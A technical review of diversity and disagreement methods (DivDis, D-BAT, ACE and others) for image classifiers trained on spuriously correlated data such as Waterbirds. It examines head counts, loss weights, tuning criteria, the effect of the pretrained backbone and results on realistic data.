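Data with more features leaves room for more heads, but some of those heads can be useless. Suppose each of the four collage images is coded 0 or 1 according to its class. A head could look at any three of them and answer 1 when an odd number are 1. In the source data all four codes match, so this rule fits every label. On target data where the images vary independently, the rule is independent of each single feature. There are four such rules, so eight heads can fit the source labels with no mutual information between any two of them, even though only four correspond to an image. The loss does not prevent this, but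 such rules are hard for networks to learn, which probably prevents the problem in practice.

### What happens with 64 heads

Benoit and colleagues also trained DivDis with up to 64 heads on Waterbirds-CC, using the same ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 as DivDis's inventors. The best head's worst-group accuracy fell as the number of heads grew. They suspect that with more than about eight heads, training no longer reduces the disagreement loss properly, because that loss is averaged over all pairs of heads.

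The arithmetic supports them. Two identical, certain heads add 0.69 to the loss when they are the only pair, but 0.0003 when they are one of the 2,016 pairs among 64 heads. Each head belongs to 63 of those pairs, which makes up part of the difference. But if the source losses are summed over heads while the disagreement loss is averaged over pairs, the push on each head is inversely proportional to the number of heads, so at 64 heads it is 1/32 as strong as at two.

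Raising the weight α along with the number of heads would be a simple correction, but Benoit and colleagues don't report trying it. They suggest using the most similar pair of heads instead of the average over all pairs. The decline is therefore evidence against adding heads without changing anything else, but more heads might still help if the method were adjusted for them. Benoit and colleagues judged that an equally large D-BAT experiment would take too much computation, since each D-BAT model is a complete network, whereas each extra DivDis head on the collages added only 34 parameters to a network of about 3,400.

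Daniels and colleagues used two heads in all their ACE experiments. Their definition allows more, but one version of the loss would stop working after a few more heads were added. It gives each possible pattern of disagreement its own quota of target images, and F heads with two classes have 2^F − 2 such patterns. With a bound of 0.5 and a batch of 64 images, a total quota of 32 images is divided equally among the patterns. Each pattern gets 16 images with two heads, 5 with three and 1 with five. With six heads there are 62 patterns, so the quota rounds down to zero and the disagreement loss disappears. The combined version, which uses one quota for all patterns, avoids this.

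### Averaging the heads, and paying for the choice

Larger sets look better when nobody has to pick a head. Pagliardini and colleagues averaged the predictions of up to five D-BAT models on Waterbirds and Office-Home, and these ensembles beat ordinary ones of the same size. But averaging hurts when one model relies on the spurious feature. With two D-BAT models on Waterbirds, the average scored 87.5% and the better model alone scored 88.7%. On Camelyon17, the figures were 91.9% and 93.1%. The average did better only on Office-Home, which has no named spurious feature, scoring 52.7% against 51.1%.

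Picking one head from a larger set also takes more labels, but not many more. Lee and colleagues proved that the number of randomly chosen target labels sufficient to find the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ is

$$m=\frac{2\,(\log 2N-\log\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the second best. For a gap of 10 percentage points and a 5% chance of error, this gives about 880 labels for two heads and 1,570 for 64. The gap matters far more than the head count, since halving it quadruples the requirement, and 64 heads are likely to include several that are nearly as good as the best. These figures are cautious guarantees. The DivDis experiments usually managed with 16 labels by choosing the images on which the heads disagreed most.

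### How much weight to put on disagreement

Tuning α did not rescue either method when the target data had the wrong mix rate, as Benoit and colleagues found on the image pairs. The weight matters in other ways, and the published values vary enormously. Daniels and colleagues used these:

| Dataset | DivDis | D-BAT | ACE, bound 0.1 | ACE, bound 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy clusters | 1 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1 |
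| Digit and clothing | 1.5 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Digit and vehicle | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Waterbirds-CC | 6 | 0.15 | 8 | 3 |
| CelebA-CC | 1.5 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Sentence pairs, two classes | 64 | 0.1 | 6 | 6 |

The DivDis weights span a factor of 64 and the D-BAT weights a factor of 30. The ACE weights stay within a factor of eight at either bound, so a poor guess would probably do less harm there.

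Different teams also chose very different weights for the same task. For DivDis on pairs of digits and vehicles, Daniels and colleagues used 1.5, Lee and colleagues 10, and Benoit and colleagues 50. Part of the difference may come from how implementations scale the sum over pairs of heads. The code printed in the DivDis paper divides this sum by the square of the number of heads, so with two heads a stated weight of 10 amounts to 2.5 in the formula given earlier. A weight copied from one implementation to another could easily be wrong by a factor of four.

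The disagreement is larger for D-BAT. Daniels and colleagues write that its inventors found weights between 0.0001 and 0.01 effective, yet five of their own six weights are above that range. The D-BAT paper reports a wider range, from 0.000001 to 1. Its best weight was 0.0001 on ordinary Waterbirds and 0.00001 on Office-Home.

Daniels and colleagues also ran D-BAT on ordinary Waterbirds, reusing the settings from their earlier experiments, including a weight of 0.15, which is 1,500 times the value Pagliardini and colleagues had found best. The head matched to the bird averaged 60.2%, with a spread of 19 points between runs, compared with 88.7% for the better model in the original paper. The weight alone can't be blamed for this gap, because there were other differences, including much shorter training. With the same settings, accuracy rose to 89.6% when Daniels and colleagues gave the first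 model the true background labels, so the weight was evidently workable once the first model had learned the background cleanly. A large weight seems most harmful when the first model has learned a mixture of bird and background, because the second must then contradict both.

### Does a lower loss mean more disagreement?

Choosing settings by the loss makes sense only if the loss measures disagreement properly. The number of disagreements changes in jumps and gives no gradient, so training uses a smooth substitute. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) asked in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* whether minimising such a substitute also maximises disagreement.

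Their target quantity, the disagreement discrepancy, fits D-BAT closely. For a new model it is

$$d=\alpha\cdot P_{\text{target}}(\text{new model contradicts the earlier one})-P_{\text{source}}(\text{new model contradicts the labels})$$

The weight α at which training rewards contradicting the earlier model depends on the kind of image. If that model gives the source label for a kind of image that makes up a share s of the source data and t of the target data, training rewards contradicting it when αt is greater than s. Cows on grass are half of the source photographs and, at a mix rate of 0.5, a quarter of the target ones, so the threshold for them is α = 2. That matches the limit found earlier for very confident heads. For an image unlike anything in the source data, s is zero, so any positive weight is enough. A small weight therefore protects the source labels, but training still rewards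 recognising target images and reversing the answer on them.

Marchant and colleagues proved that two common disagreement losses, both published in 2023, can reach their minimum without maximising the discrepancy when there are more than two classes. One rewards the new model for spreading its probability evenly over the classes that the earlier model did not choose. For example, if there are five classes and αt is twice s for some kind of image, disagreeing is best. But the combined loss is lowest when the new model gives 1/3 to the earlier model's class and 1/6 to each of the other four. The earlier model's class is still the new model's top answer, so the two models agree. With two classes, the new model gives 1/3 to the earlier model's class and 2/3 to the other, so the models disagree as intended.

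They propose a loss of −log(1 − q), where q is the probability that the new model gives to the earlier model's class. Across 130 combinations of model and dataset shift, this loss gave the highest measured disagreement discrepancy in almost 80% of cases. They also prove that it is consistent for any number of classes, although this result seems to need a further condition. In the five-class example, minimizing the new loss also gives the earlier model's class a probability of 1/3, and the loss does not depend on how the other 2/3 is divided. If the model divides it evenly, each of the other four classes gets 1/6, so the top answer is again the earlier model's.

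Little of this is evidence against the experiments with DivDis, D-BAT and ACE. Marchant and colleagues note that D-BAT's loss lacks a formal guarantee, but they don't prove it inconsistent. When there are two classes and the earlier model is certain of its answers, D-BAT's loss reduces to exactly the one they recommend. So D-BAT's difficulties on two-class tasks probably don't come from a loss that fails to measure disagreement. Marchant and colleagues do not analyse mutual information or the ACE loss.

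### Can source accuracy guide the tuning?

Most of the favourable results depended on some labels from outside the source data. Pagliardini and colleagues chose D-BAT's weight by accuracy on labelled validation images. For Waterbirds and Office-Home, these images came from the same distribution as the test images, and for Camelyon17 they came from a hospital other than the test hospital. The DivDis scores listed earlier as tuned without group labels were still tuned by average accuracy on labelled target data.

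Lee and colleagues argue that DivDis doesn't need even that, because labelled source data are enough to tune it. On ordinary Waterbirds they tried a grid of values for the two weights, one on mutual information and the other on the penalty for constant answers. For each combination they measured average accuracy on held-out source data, and both average and worst-group accuracy on target data. The three rose and fell together, and a similar grid on ordinary CelebA gave the same pattern.

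Daniels and colleagues disagree, because under a complete correlation, source accuracy can't be used to tell whether any head has found the second feature. Across five datasets with complete correlations, they found essentially no relationship between source loss and error on both features for DivDis.

The choice of datasets could explain much of this. If the held-out source images in ordinary Waterbirds have the same 5% of mismatched backgrounds as the training images, a background classifier scores about 95% on them and a perfect bird classifier scores 100%. Source accuracy can then distinguish the two classifiers, but it can't in Waterbirds-CC, where both score 100%.

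Source accuracy can still reveal when the weight is so large that heads start contradicting the source labels, because accuracy then falls on both source and target data. This could explain part of the pattern in the DivDis grid, which included mutual-information weights as high as 1,000. Source accuracy cannot reveal a weight that is too small, because even with a weight of zero, two heads can both learn the background and fit every source label.

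The results for the other methods fit this reading. Source loss was a good guide for D-BAT, whose main risk is too much disagreement. For ACE, lower source loss went with higher test error. But the two papers also used different metrics, accuracy on the intended feature in one and error on both features in the other. Running the same grid on both versions of Waterbirds would separate these explanations, but neither paper reports doing so.

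### ACE's validation loss

Daniels and colleagues choose the training settings without target labels, using the total loss on held-out data instead of source accuracy. They add the source loss to the disagreement loss on unlabelled target images, with the weight fixed at 1 regardless of the weight used in training, and keep the settings that give the lowest sum.

This is a reasonable choice for ACE, because heads that match the true features minimize both parts whenever the bound on the mix rate holds. The total was almost perfectly correlated with test accuracy on the two features. For DivDis and D-BAT, the strength of the correlation depended on the mix rate, and the criterion worked well when the rate suited the method.

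The criterion is rather unfair to D-BAT. Daniels and colleagues say that its weight of 1 on disagreement is usually too large for D-BAT, and that choosing models this way gave extremely poor results on ordinary Waterbirds. They therefore used source performance to decide when to stop training D-BAT, but not to choose its training weight. A criterion that overvalues disagreement tends to favour large training weights, which may be why theirs are so far above the Waterbirds value in the D-BAT paper.

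ACE's near-perfect correlation comes from datasets built around two known features, with few obvious competing features. Like the training loss, the validation loss can't distinguish a watermark head from an animal head. It can only show that a pair of heads fits the labels and disagrees confidently in a way that generalizes to new images.

### Choosing the bound on the mix rate

ACE's other important setting is the lower bound on the mix rate, and a poor choice can lower performance by more than 15 points. Daniels and colleagues propose choosing it from the validation loss too. Because the loss is averaged over the selected images, it shouldn't change much as the bound rises until the bound passes the true mix rate. Beyond that point, the selection includes images on which the true features agree.

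In the running example, suppose the true mix rate is 0.25, split equally between the two directions, and the animal and ground heads are both 90% confident.

| Bound | ACE loss of the correct pair |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.421 |
| 0.2 | 0.421 |
| 0.25 | 0.421 |
| 0.3 | 1.154 |
| 0.4 | 2.069 |
| 0.5 | 2.619 |

The best bound is the highest one before the loss rises. In practice the rise will be less sharp, because training fits new heads for every bound. If the heads can disagree on some other attribute, they can use it to meet a bound that the true features can't, and the loss stays low beyond the true mix rate.

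Daniels and colleagues tested the idea on four image datasets, varying both the total bound and the bound for the rarer direction of disagreement. The validation loss gave a very strong signal on the two kinds of image pair and a moderate one on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC. Using this signal to choose a bound requires a threshold for how much the loss may increase. They suggest the highest bound whose loss is within the lowest 20%, but describe this once as the 20th percentile and once as 20% of the range. These can give different answers, and the percentile also depends on which bounds one tries.

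They chose the threshold knowing the true mix rates and the test results, as they acknowledge, so its success on these four datasets is not an independent test. The search also takes a lot of compute, since every candidate bound requires its own training run.

A small labelled sample could provide a check. If the ordinary ERM model follows the spurious feature closely, its error rate on randomly chosen target images is roughly the mix rate. With 100 labelled images and a true rate of 0.25, the estimate would usually be within about 0.09. That is accurate enough to reject a bound of 0.5, but the check uses the target labels that the procedure was meant to avoid.

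## How much of the result comes from the pretrained network?

The disagreement losses give an animal head and a watermark head the same score, so something else must determine which of them training finds. The backbone has a large influence on this. It turns each image into a list of numbers, called the image's representation, which is the heads' only input. DivDis and D-BAT usually start from a backbone pretrained on another task, and a new head tends to pick up the features that this backbone represents strongly.

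The pretrained network influences which features a linear head relies on, because it determines how strongly each feature appears in the representation. The head multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that one number is 1 for cows and −1 for camels, while another is 0.1 with a watermark and −0.1 without one, and that both features predict the source labels perfectly. If the weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the size of its number. The head then multiplies the weight by that number, so a feature's effect on the output grows with the square of its size, and the watermark has only a hundredth of the animal's effect. If the backbone swapped these sizes, the head would rely mostly on the watermark, even with the same images, labels and loss. DivDis and D-BAT normally continue training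 the backbone too, so pretraining influences the result but doesn't fully determine it.

### The same network with and without pretraining

Benoit and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds with a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. They started it either from random weights or from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes.

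| Method | Starting weights | Agreement score | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | Random | 0.89 | 25.3% |
| D-BAT | ImageNet | 0.86 | 59.1% |
| DivDis | Random | 0.91 | 28.9% |
| DivDis | ImageNet | 0.86 | 81.3% |

Pretraining added 34 points for D-BAT and 52 for DivDis, while the agreement scores fell slightly. The heads found learnable labellings in every case, and pretraining mainly changed which labelling they found. But Benoit and colleagues measured all the agreement scores with networks trained from random weights. Pretraining changes which labellings a network learns easily, so these scores can't show whether it had made the bird labelling especially easy to learn.

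This comparison has no ERM baseline, so it doesn't separate the benefit of pretraining from the benefit of disagreement. A larger survey by the same team does, on Waterbirds-CC:

| Starting weights of the ResNet-50 | ERM | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| ImageNet | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |

Pretraining alone raised worst-group accuracy by 21.5 points. Without pretraining, disagreement added 6.4 points for D-BAT and 16.4 for DivDis. If these gains simply added up, a pretrained network would reach 36.5% with D-BAT and 46.5% with DivDis. The actual scores are 31 points higher for D-BAT and 24 points higher for DivDis, so about half of D-BAT's total improvement and two fifths of DivDis's required both pretraining and disagreement. From random weights, even the better DivDis head did worse than guessing on its worst group, misclassifying about three quarters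 of the images.

ImageNet's classes include dozens of kinds of bird, so the pretrained network had already learned from human labels to tell birds apart. Some of the information about the intended feature may therefore have come from those labels, with the target images only helping to bring it out. The methods might do much worse on an intended feature that was no use in pretraining. Pretraining a network on ImageNet without its birds would test this directly, but Benoit and colleagues varied the pretraining method, not the data.

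Other diversity methods also depend on pretraining. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses a method by Teney and colleagues that trains linear heads on a fixed backbone and pushes them to be orthogonal. The method failed when the backbone was not pretrained.

### Did anyone reproduce the original DivDis result?

The 81.3% for DivDis may not be a replication of the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported on Waterbirds-CC, although the figures are close. Benoit and colleagues label the dataset in that experiment Waterbirds, without the suffix they use elsewhere for the version with a complete correlation. The table lists each result under the dataset name its team used.

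| Dataset | Team | DivDis, worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | Lee and colleagues | 82.4% |
| Waterbirds-CC | Benoit and colleagues | 70.5% |
| Waterbirds | Lee and colleagues, tuned without group labels | 81.0% |
| Waterbirds | Benoit and colleagues | 81.3% |
| Waterbirds | Daniels and colleagues | 67.7% |

If the labels are right, the 81.3% supports the original result on ordinary Waterbirds, although Daniels and colleagues later found a much lower figure. On Waterbirds-CC, Benoit and colleagues measured a score 12 points below the original, more than twice the spread between their runs.

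Benoit and colleagues ran the published DivDis code, but their setup differed in several ways. They used a ready-made version of Waterbirds from the WILDS software library, while Lee and colleagues had rebuilt the dataset from scratch. Benoit and colleagues also turned off the random image alterations that DivDis applies by default during training, to make the comparison with D-BAT fair. Either change could have lowered the score. Their method of choosing the head probably didn't lower it, since they assumed a perfect selector.

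The ERM baselines on Waterbirds-CC also differ widely, at 7.0% in the original paper and 30.1% in the later one. This difference can't come from the disagreement loss, because ERM doesn't use it. Benoit and colleagues reproduced a large gain over ERM, but it was 40 points, compared with 75 in the original.

### Ten backbones on two datasets

The survey covered ten backbones, and both methods used two heads. Some backbones were ResNet-50s and the others were vision transformers (ViTs), which divide an image into patches and process them together. Two started from random weights. The other eight had all been through pretraining on ImageNet, but by different methods:

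- Three networks learned from ImageNet's labels in the usual way or, in the "robust" version, while tiny changes to the pixels tried to mislead them.
- SwAV, SimCLRv2, MoCo-v2 and DINO ignore the labels and train a network to represent altered versions of the same image similarly.
- MAE also ignores the labels, and trains a network to fill in hidden patches.

The figures are worst-group accuracies for Waterbirds-CC and average accuracies for Office-Home. The D-BAT columns show the second model's accuracy, and the DivDis columns show the better head's accuracy.

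| Backbone | Waterbirds-CC: ERM | D-BAT | DivDis | Office-Home: ERM | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, random weights | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 7.0% | 22.6% | 20.4% | 20.6% | 21.3% | 23.1% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLRv2 | 9.2% | 15.4% | 22.5% | 43.9% | 46.1% | 39.6% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% | 25.2% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
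| ResNet-50, labels, robust | 20.9% | 49.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% | 55.5% | 51.4% |
| ResNet-50, labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| ViT, random weights | 13.5% | 8.6% | 7.8% | 5.1% | 8.1% | 9.4% |
| ViT, MAE | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| ViT, DINO | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% | 55.5% | 61.6% | 10.3% |
| ViT, labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% |

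For each method and dataset, the best backbone beat the second best by 10 to 21 points. For every method, the ResNet-50 pretrained with labels was best on Waterbirds-CC and the transformer pretrained with labels was best on Office-Home. Choosing a backbone by its Office-Home results would have hurt DivDis on Waterbirds-CC, where it scored 22.7% with the transformer, 48 points below its score with the ResNet-50 and 10 points below ERM with the same transformer.

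The kind of pretraining matters. In the ResNet-50 rows for Waterbirds-CC, DivDis did no better with SwAV or SimCLRv2 pretraining than with random weights, although its SwAV score varied by about 17 points between runs. Supervised pretraining gave by far the best results. ImageNet's bird labels may have helped, but the pretraining methods also differ in other ways.

ImageNet accuracy was a poor basis for choosing a pretrained network. After fine-tuning, the MAE transformer was the most accurate of these networks on ImageNet, but it trailed the best backbone by 12 to 32 points in the four comparisons. ERM accuracy on the task itself could also be a poor basis. MoCo-v2 had the highest ERM score on Waterbirds-CC but gained only half a point from D-BAT, while MAE started at 11.9% and gained 44 points. An ERM score reflects the feature a network learns first and is of little use for predicting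 what a second model could find.

A method can score low even when the backbone has the right features. With DINO on Office-Home, ERM reached 55.5% and D-BAT 61.6%, so the representation was good enough for the task, but DivDis scored 10.3%. Something probably went wrong in training its two heads together. Benoit and colleagues used the same optimiser and learning rate for every backbone, and tried only three values of the disagreement weight for DivDis. The low ERM scores of SwAV and MoCo-v2 on Office-Home also suggest that the shared optimiser and learning rate suited some networks poorly. The survey therefore shows how sensitive the methods are to the backbone with modest tuning, and more tuning might narrow some of the gaps.

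The backbone matters even more on Office-Home, where ERM alone ranged from 5.1% to 75.9% depending on the backbone. The second D-BAT model never scored more than about six points above ERM with the same backbone, and DivDis scored below ERM with seven of the ten backbones.

Searching for a good backbone also requires labels. Trying ten backbones with two heads each produces 20 candidates. If the best candidate led the next by 10 percentage points, about 1,340 randomly chosen target labels would guarantee a 95% chance of finding it, according to the formula of Lee and colleagues. Fewer would probably be enough in practice, but the search also requires more training runs.

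The comparison of ACE with the older methods doesn't show whether ACE is less sensitive to the choice of pretrained network, because Daniels and colleagues used a ResNet-50 for all the photographs and image pairs.

### When the unlabelled data decide which architecture works

The best architecture can also change when only the target data change. Benoit and colleagues demonstrated this for D-BAT with a constructed version of CIFAR-10. They compared a multilayer perceptron, a simple network without convolutions, with an 18-layer ResNet. The experiment worked as follows:

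1. The intended labelling put aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer in one class, and dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks in the other.
2. From the learnable labellings that Atanov and colleagues had discovered, they took one that suited the perceptron and one that suited the ResNet. Each network found its own labelling easier to learn than the other's, and easier than the intended one.
3. The source data contained only images on which all three labellings matched, about 12,000 in total. Ordinary training on these images should lead each network to the labelling that suits it.
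4. They trained each network once more on the source data and used its predictions on all the other images to replace its labelling there. This made each labelling fit its network even better.
5. They built two target datasets of about 24,000 images. In one, the perceptron's labelling contradicted the intended one on every image, while the ResNet's was unrelated to it. In the other, these roles were reversed.

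They then trained two D-BAT models with each architecture and tested them on held-out images of the same kind as the target data.

| Labelling that always contradicts the intended one | Perceptron | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The perceptron's | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The ResNet's | 55.4% | 77.0% |

The results follow from how D-BAT depends on the mix rate. In the first target dataset, the mix rate between the intended labelling and the one the perceptron learns first is 1, which is ideal for D-BAT. The ResNet learns a different labelling first, and for it the mix rate on the same images is 0.5. The relevant mix rate therefore depends on the network as well as the data. When Benoit and colleagues gradually changed the target data from one version to the other, each architecture's accuracy moved steadily between its good and bad results.

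The 89.2% doesn't prove that the second model had learned the intended classes, because a dataset-detecting head would also score well at a mix rate of 1. Such a head is less likely here, though, since the source and target images both come from CIFAR-10.

The reversal was less pronounced when a vision transformer replaced the perceptron. The transformer scored 76.4% and the ResNet 58.1% on the target data that favoured the transformer. On the data that favoured the ResNet, the ResNet scored 79.0% and the transformer 68.1%.

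Benoit and colleagues compare their construction to an adversarial attack because they used full knowledge of both networks' preferences to build it. The construction proves that such a reversal is possible, but it doesn't show how often one happens in ordinary data. They tested only D-BAT, though they expect a similar dependence for DivDis. A targeted experiment is harder to design for DivDis because it trains its heads together and pushes them to be independent.

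A recipe that worked with one backbone may fail with another on the same images. If the new backbone learns a different feature first, the mix rate for the disagreement loss changes, and the old choice of loss or ACE bound may no longer suit it. It makes sense to train a new ERM model and estimate the mix rate again after switching backbones. Benoit and colleagues suggest that future methods use a different architecture or pretraining method for each head, so that the result depends less on one choice, but they did not test this idea.

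### Newer pretrained models

The backbones in the survey date from 2021 or earlier. Larger pretrained models don't remove the preference for the spurious feature, as *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) shows for CLIP and SigLIP 2, which were trained on images paired with captions. When the spurious correlation in Waterbirds was 95%, a linear classifier trained on the models' fixed representations reached worst-group accuracies of 61.6% with CLIP and 67.4% with SigLIP 2. When the correlation was 100%, these accuracies fell to 24.5% and 21.9%.

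The information about the bird was still available. With a 95% correlation, a method that retrains the last layer on examples that break that correlation reached 91.3% and 92.2%. This suggests that a linear head can identify the bird from such representations if something directs it to.

Zaazou and Thomas also measured how separately the models represent an object and its background. They made 300,000 composites by pasting objects onto random scenes, then compared the representation of each composite with the sum of the representations of its object and background. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, SigLIP 2 scored 0.91 and CLIP 0.82. Transformers of the same size with other kinds of pretraining scored between 0.66 and 0.75. A representation that is nearly the sum of object and background should suit two linear heads, because each could use one part. Zaazou and Thomas did not train heads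 to disagree, so they did not test this prediction.

Instead, they trained the backbone further, using cut-out birds and random backgrounds, to give the same bird the same representation whatever the scene behind it. An ordinary linear classifier trained on the completely correlated data then reached 91.8% with CLIP and 92.7% with SigLIP 2, about 70 points more than before, without any disagreement loss. This approach requires knowing in advance that the background is the spurious feature, which users of diversity methods may not know. The extra training also used the bird and scene collections from which Waterbirds was made, so it was unusually well matched to the test.

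## Do the gains persist on realistic image data?

Most of the experiments so far used purpose-built data. In realistic collections, a few source images usually break the correlation, many properties of an image may predict its label, and suitable unlabelled images may not exist. DivDis and ACE still help when there are a few exceptions to the correlation, but there is much less evidence that diversity methods can handle many predictive features or work without suitable unlabelled images.

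### When some source images break the correlation

The ordinary Waterbirds dataset keeps the 240 training images that break the correlation. Daniels and colleagues ran the main methods on it with the same settings as in their complete-correlation experiments, except that ACE used its full bound from the start of training. The table gives each accuracy with its spread.

| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
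|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.7 ± 2.9% | 63.1 ± 2.9% | 51.1 ± 10.2% |
| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2% | 72.9 ± 1.3% | 67.7 ± 8.1% |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4% | 90.7 ± 1.1% | 70.9 ± 2.3% |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 ± 1.3% | 74.0 ± 3.6% | 53.9 ± 12.8% |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4% | 68.7 ± 1.5% | 33.1 ± 23.4% |

In the worst group, DivDis scored 17 points higher than ERM, and ACE with a bound of 0.5 scored 20 points higher. ERM's score varied by 10 points, so the size of these gains is uncertain. ACE with a bound of 0.1 did no better than ERM there. As before, Daniels and colleagues used test labels to match the heads to the features.

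DivDis learned a good bird head but not a good background head. Bird and background are unrelated in the test images, so a perfect bird classifier would score 50% on the background. The DivDis background head scores 72.9%, about halfway between a perfect bird classifier and a perfect background classifier.

The exceptions in the source data probably do not explain DivDis's weak background head. If heads are 90% confident, a pure bird head has an average source loss of 0.105. A pure background head gets 5% of the source images wrong, which raises its loss to 0.215. That extra 0.11 is small compared with the penalty for not separating the features. In the earlier calculation with balanced classes, two identical heads had a mutual information of 0.222, which adds about 1.3 to the total loss at the weight of 6 that Daniels and colleagues used for DivDis.

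Training the second head on the true background labels of the source images raised DivDis's background accuracy from 72.9% to 92.4%, but its worst-group accuracy on the bird stayed about the same, at 66.9%. For ACE with a bound of 0.5, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.9% to 75.6%, which is within the spread. Supervising the background head therefore improved the bird head little, if at all, on this dataset.

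### How bad is D-BAT on Waterbirds?

D-BAT's 33.1% is hard to trust. The spread of 23 points means that individual runs differed widely, and there were probably few of them. Daniels and colleagues used three random seeds in their mix-rate experiments but don't report how many they used here. D-BAT also had the handicaps described earlier. Its two separate networks each got half the batch size and half the epochs, and the weight on disagreement was far above the values that worked for D-BAT's inventors.

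Another reason for doubt is that D-BAT's head matched to the bird averaged 60.2%, against 84.7% for ERM. D-BAT's first model is an ordinary ERM model, so the better of its two bird classifiers should not be much worse than ERM. Either the shortened training had already damaged the first model, or the matching assigned that model to the background.

A second comparison on the same dataset gives a more favourable result. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) trained sets of four models. The two columns below show worst-group accuracy for the best model, picked with target labels, and for the four models' combined predictions, which don't require picking a model. SED (Scalable Ensemble Diversification) is their method.

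| Training method | Best of four models | Combined predictions |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.5% | 72.0% |
| DivDis | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| D-BAT loss | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| SED | 83.5% | 80.6% |

Here the D-BAT loss did slightly better than ERM instead of much worse. Both teams found that DivDis beats D-BAT on Waterbirds, but their scores are not comparable because their ERM baselines differ by more than 20 points. The pretrained network may explain much of that gap, since Daniels and colleagues used a ResNet-50, while Rubinstein and colleagues used a large vision transformer for their main experiments. They report no spread for these figures, so the D-BAT loss's two-point advantage over the best ERM model may be noise.

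Access to target labels changes which method performs best. DivDis produced the best single model, but SED had the best combined predictions. A user who can't label any target images would get 78.3% from DivDis instead of 87.2%.

### Three or more features

When several features predict the labels equally well, a method can avoid the easiest one and still miss the intended one. The collages described earlier tested this with four images side by side. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023) used features that overlap in the same part of the image, which is closer to how features appear in photographs.

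They built three datasets in which every feature matched the label on every source image:

- Drawings of simple shapes, where colour, orientation, size and shape all predict one of three classes.
- Faces from a collection called UTKFace, where ethnicity, gender and age all predict one of two classes.
- Faces from CelebA, where pale skin and an oval face both predict one of two classes.

On each dataset, they trained 100 small ResNets to fit the labels and disagree on unlabelled images in which the features no longer coincided. They compared five disagreement losses. One was the mutual information from DivDis, and the other four rewarded different kinds of distance between the models' predictions. To find which feature each model relied on, they tested it on images whose labels followed only one feature at a time and recorded the feature on which it was most accurate.

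Without a disagreement loss, all 100 models relied on the same feature, which was colour, ethnicity or pale skin depending on the dataset. The table shows how many of the 100 moved to any other feature. The "generated" columns come from a test with artificial images, which the next part of this section covers.

| Disagreement loss | Shapes, real | Shapes, generated | UTKFace, real | UTKFace, generated | CelebA, real | CelebA, generated |
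|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (DivDis) | 14 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 9 | 11 | 24 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 4 | 29 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute distance from the average | 9 | 11 | 38 | 23 | 14 | 8 |
| Squared distance from the average | 16 | 7 | 37 | 17 | 12 | 9 |

Most models relied on the easiest feature regardless of the loss, and most of the others relied on the same alternative. With the DivDis loss and real images of shapes, 86 models relied on colour, 11 on size, 2 on shape and 1 on orientation. With the absolute-distance loss on UTKFace, 36 models relied on gender and only 2 on age.

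All four features of the shapes turned up at least once among 100 models, but this count is generous. A model counts as relying on size, for example, if it is more accurate on size than on the other three features, even if it is not very accurate on any of them. Accuracy on the features that the models had previously ignored rose by an average of only 0.5 to 8 points, depending on the dataset and the loss.

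Accuracy on the source data also suggests that many models had not learned a clean alternative. Colour alone is enough to classify every source drawing, and the models trained without disagreement scored 100%. With the squared-distance loss, 84 models still relied mainly on colour, so the average should have been at least 84% even if the other 16 had got every image wrong. The average was 72.9%, so some of the colour models must have misclassified source drawings. The DivDis loss had a milder form of the same problem, with 86 colour models and an average of 81.8%.

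This is a hard and perhaps unfair test of the losses. Three of the five, including the DivDis loss, are averages over all pairs of models. With 100 models there are 4,950 pairs, so these losses may affect any one model only weakly, as was probably the case in the experiments with 64 DivDis heads. When Scimeca and colleagues increased the number of unlabelled images to match the number of source images, the share of UTKFace models that the DivDis loss moved away from ethnicity rose from 6% to 24%, with little drop in source accuracy. The extra images made little difference for the shapes.

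Given these results, a user probably couldn't find a particular hard feature just by training a very large set of heads. The results don't establish whether a few heads could recover three or four overlapping features.

### Generating the unlabelled images

Target images on which the features conflict may be expensive or impossible to collect. DiffDiv, which Scimeca and colleagues presented at an ICLR workshop in 2025, tries to make such images from the source data using a diffusion model. This is an image generator that learns to turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in small steps.

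The surprising part is that the generator can produce combinations it has never seen. If every heart in the source drawings has one colour, it may still draw a heart in another. How often it does so depends on how long it has trained:

1. Early in training, many of its images contain new combinations, but they don't look much like the real data.
2. Later, the images look realistic and some of them still contain new combinations.
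3. With further training, it reproduces the source data almost perfectly, and the new combinations become rare.

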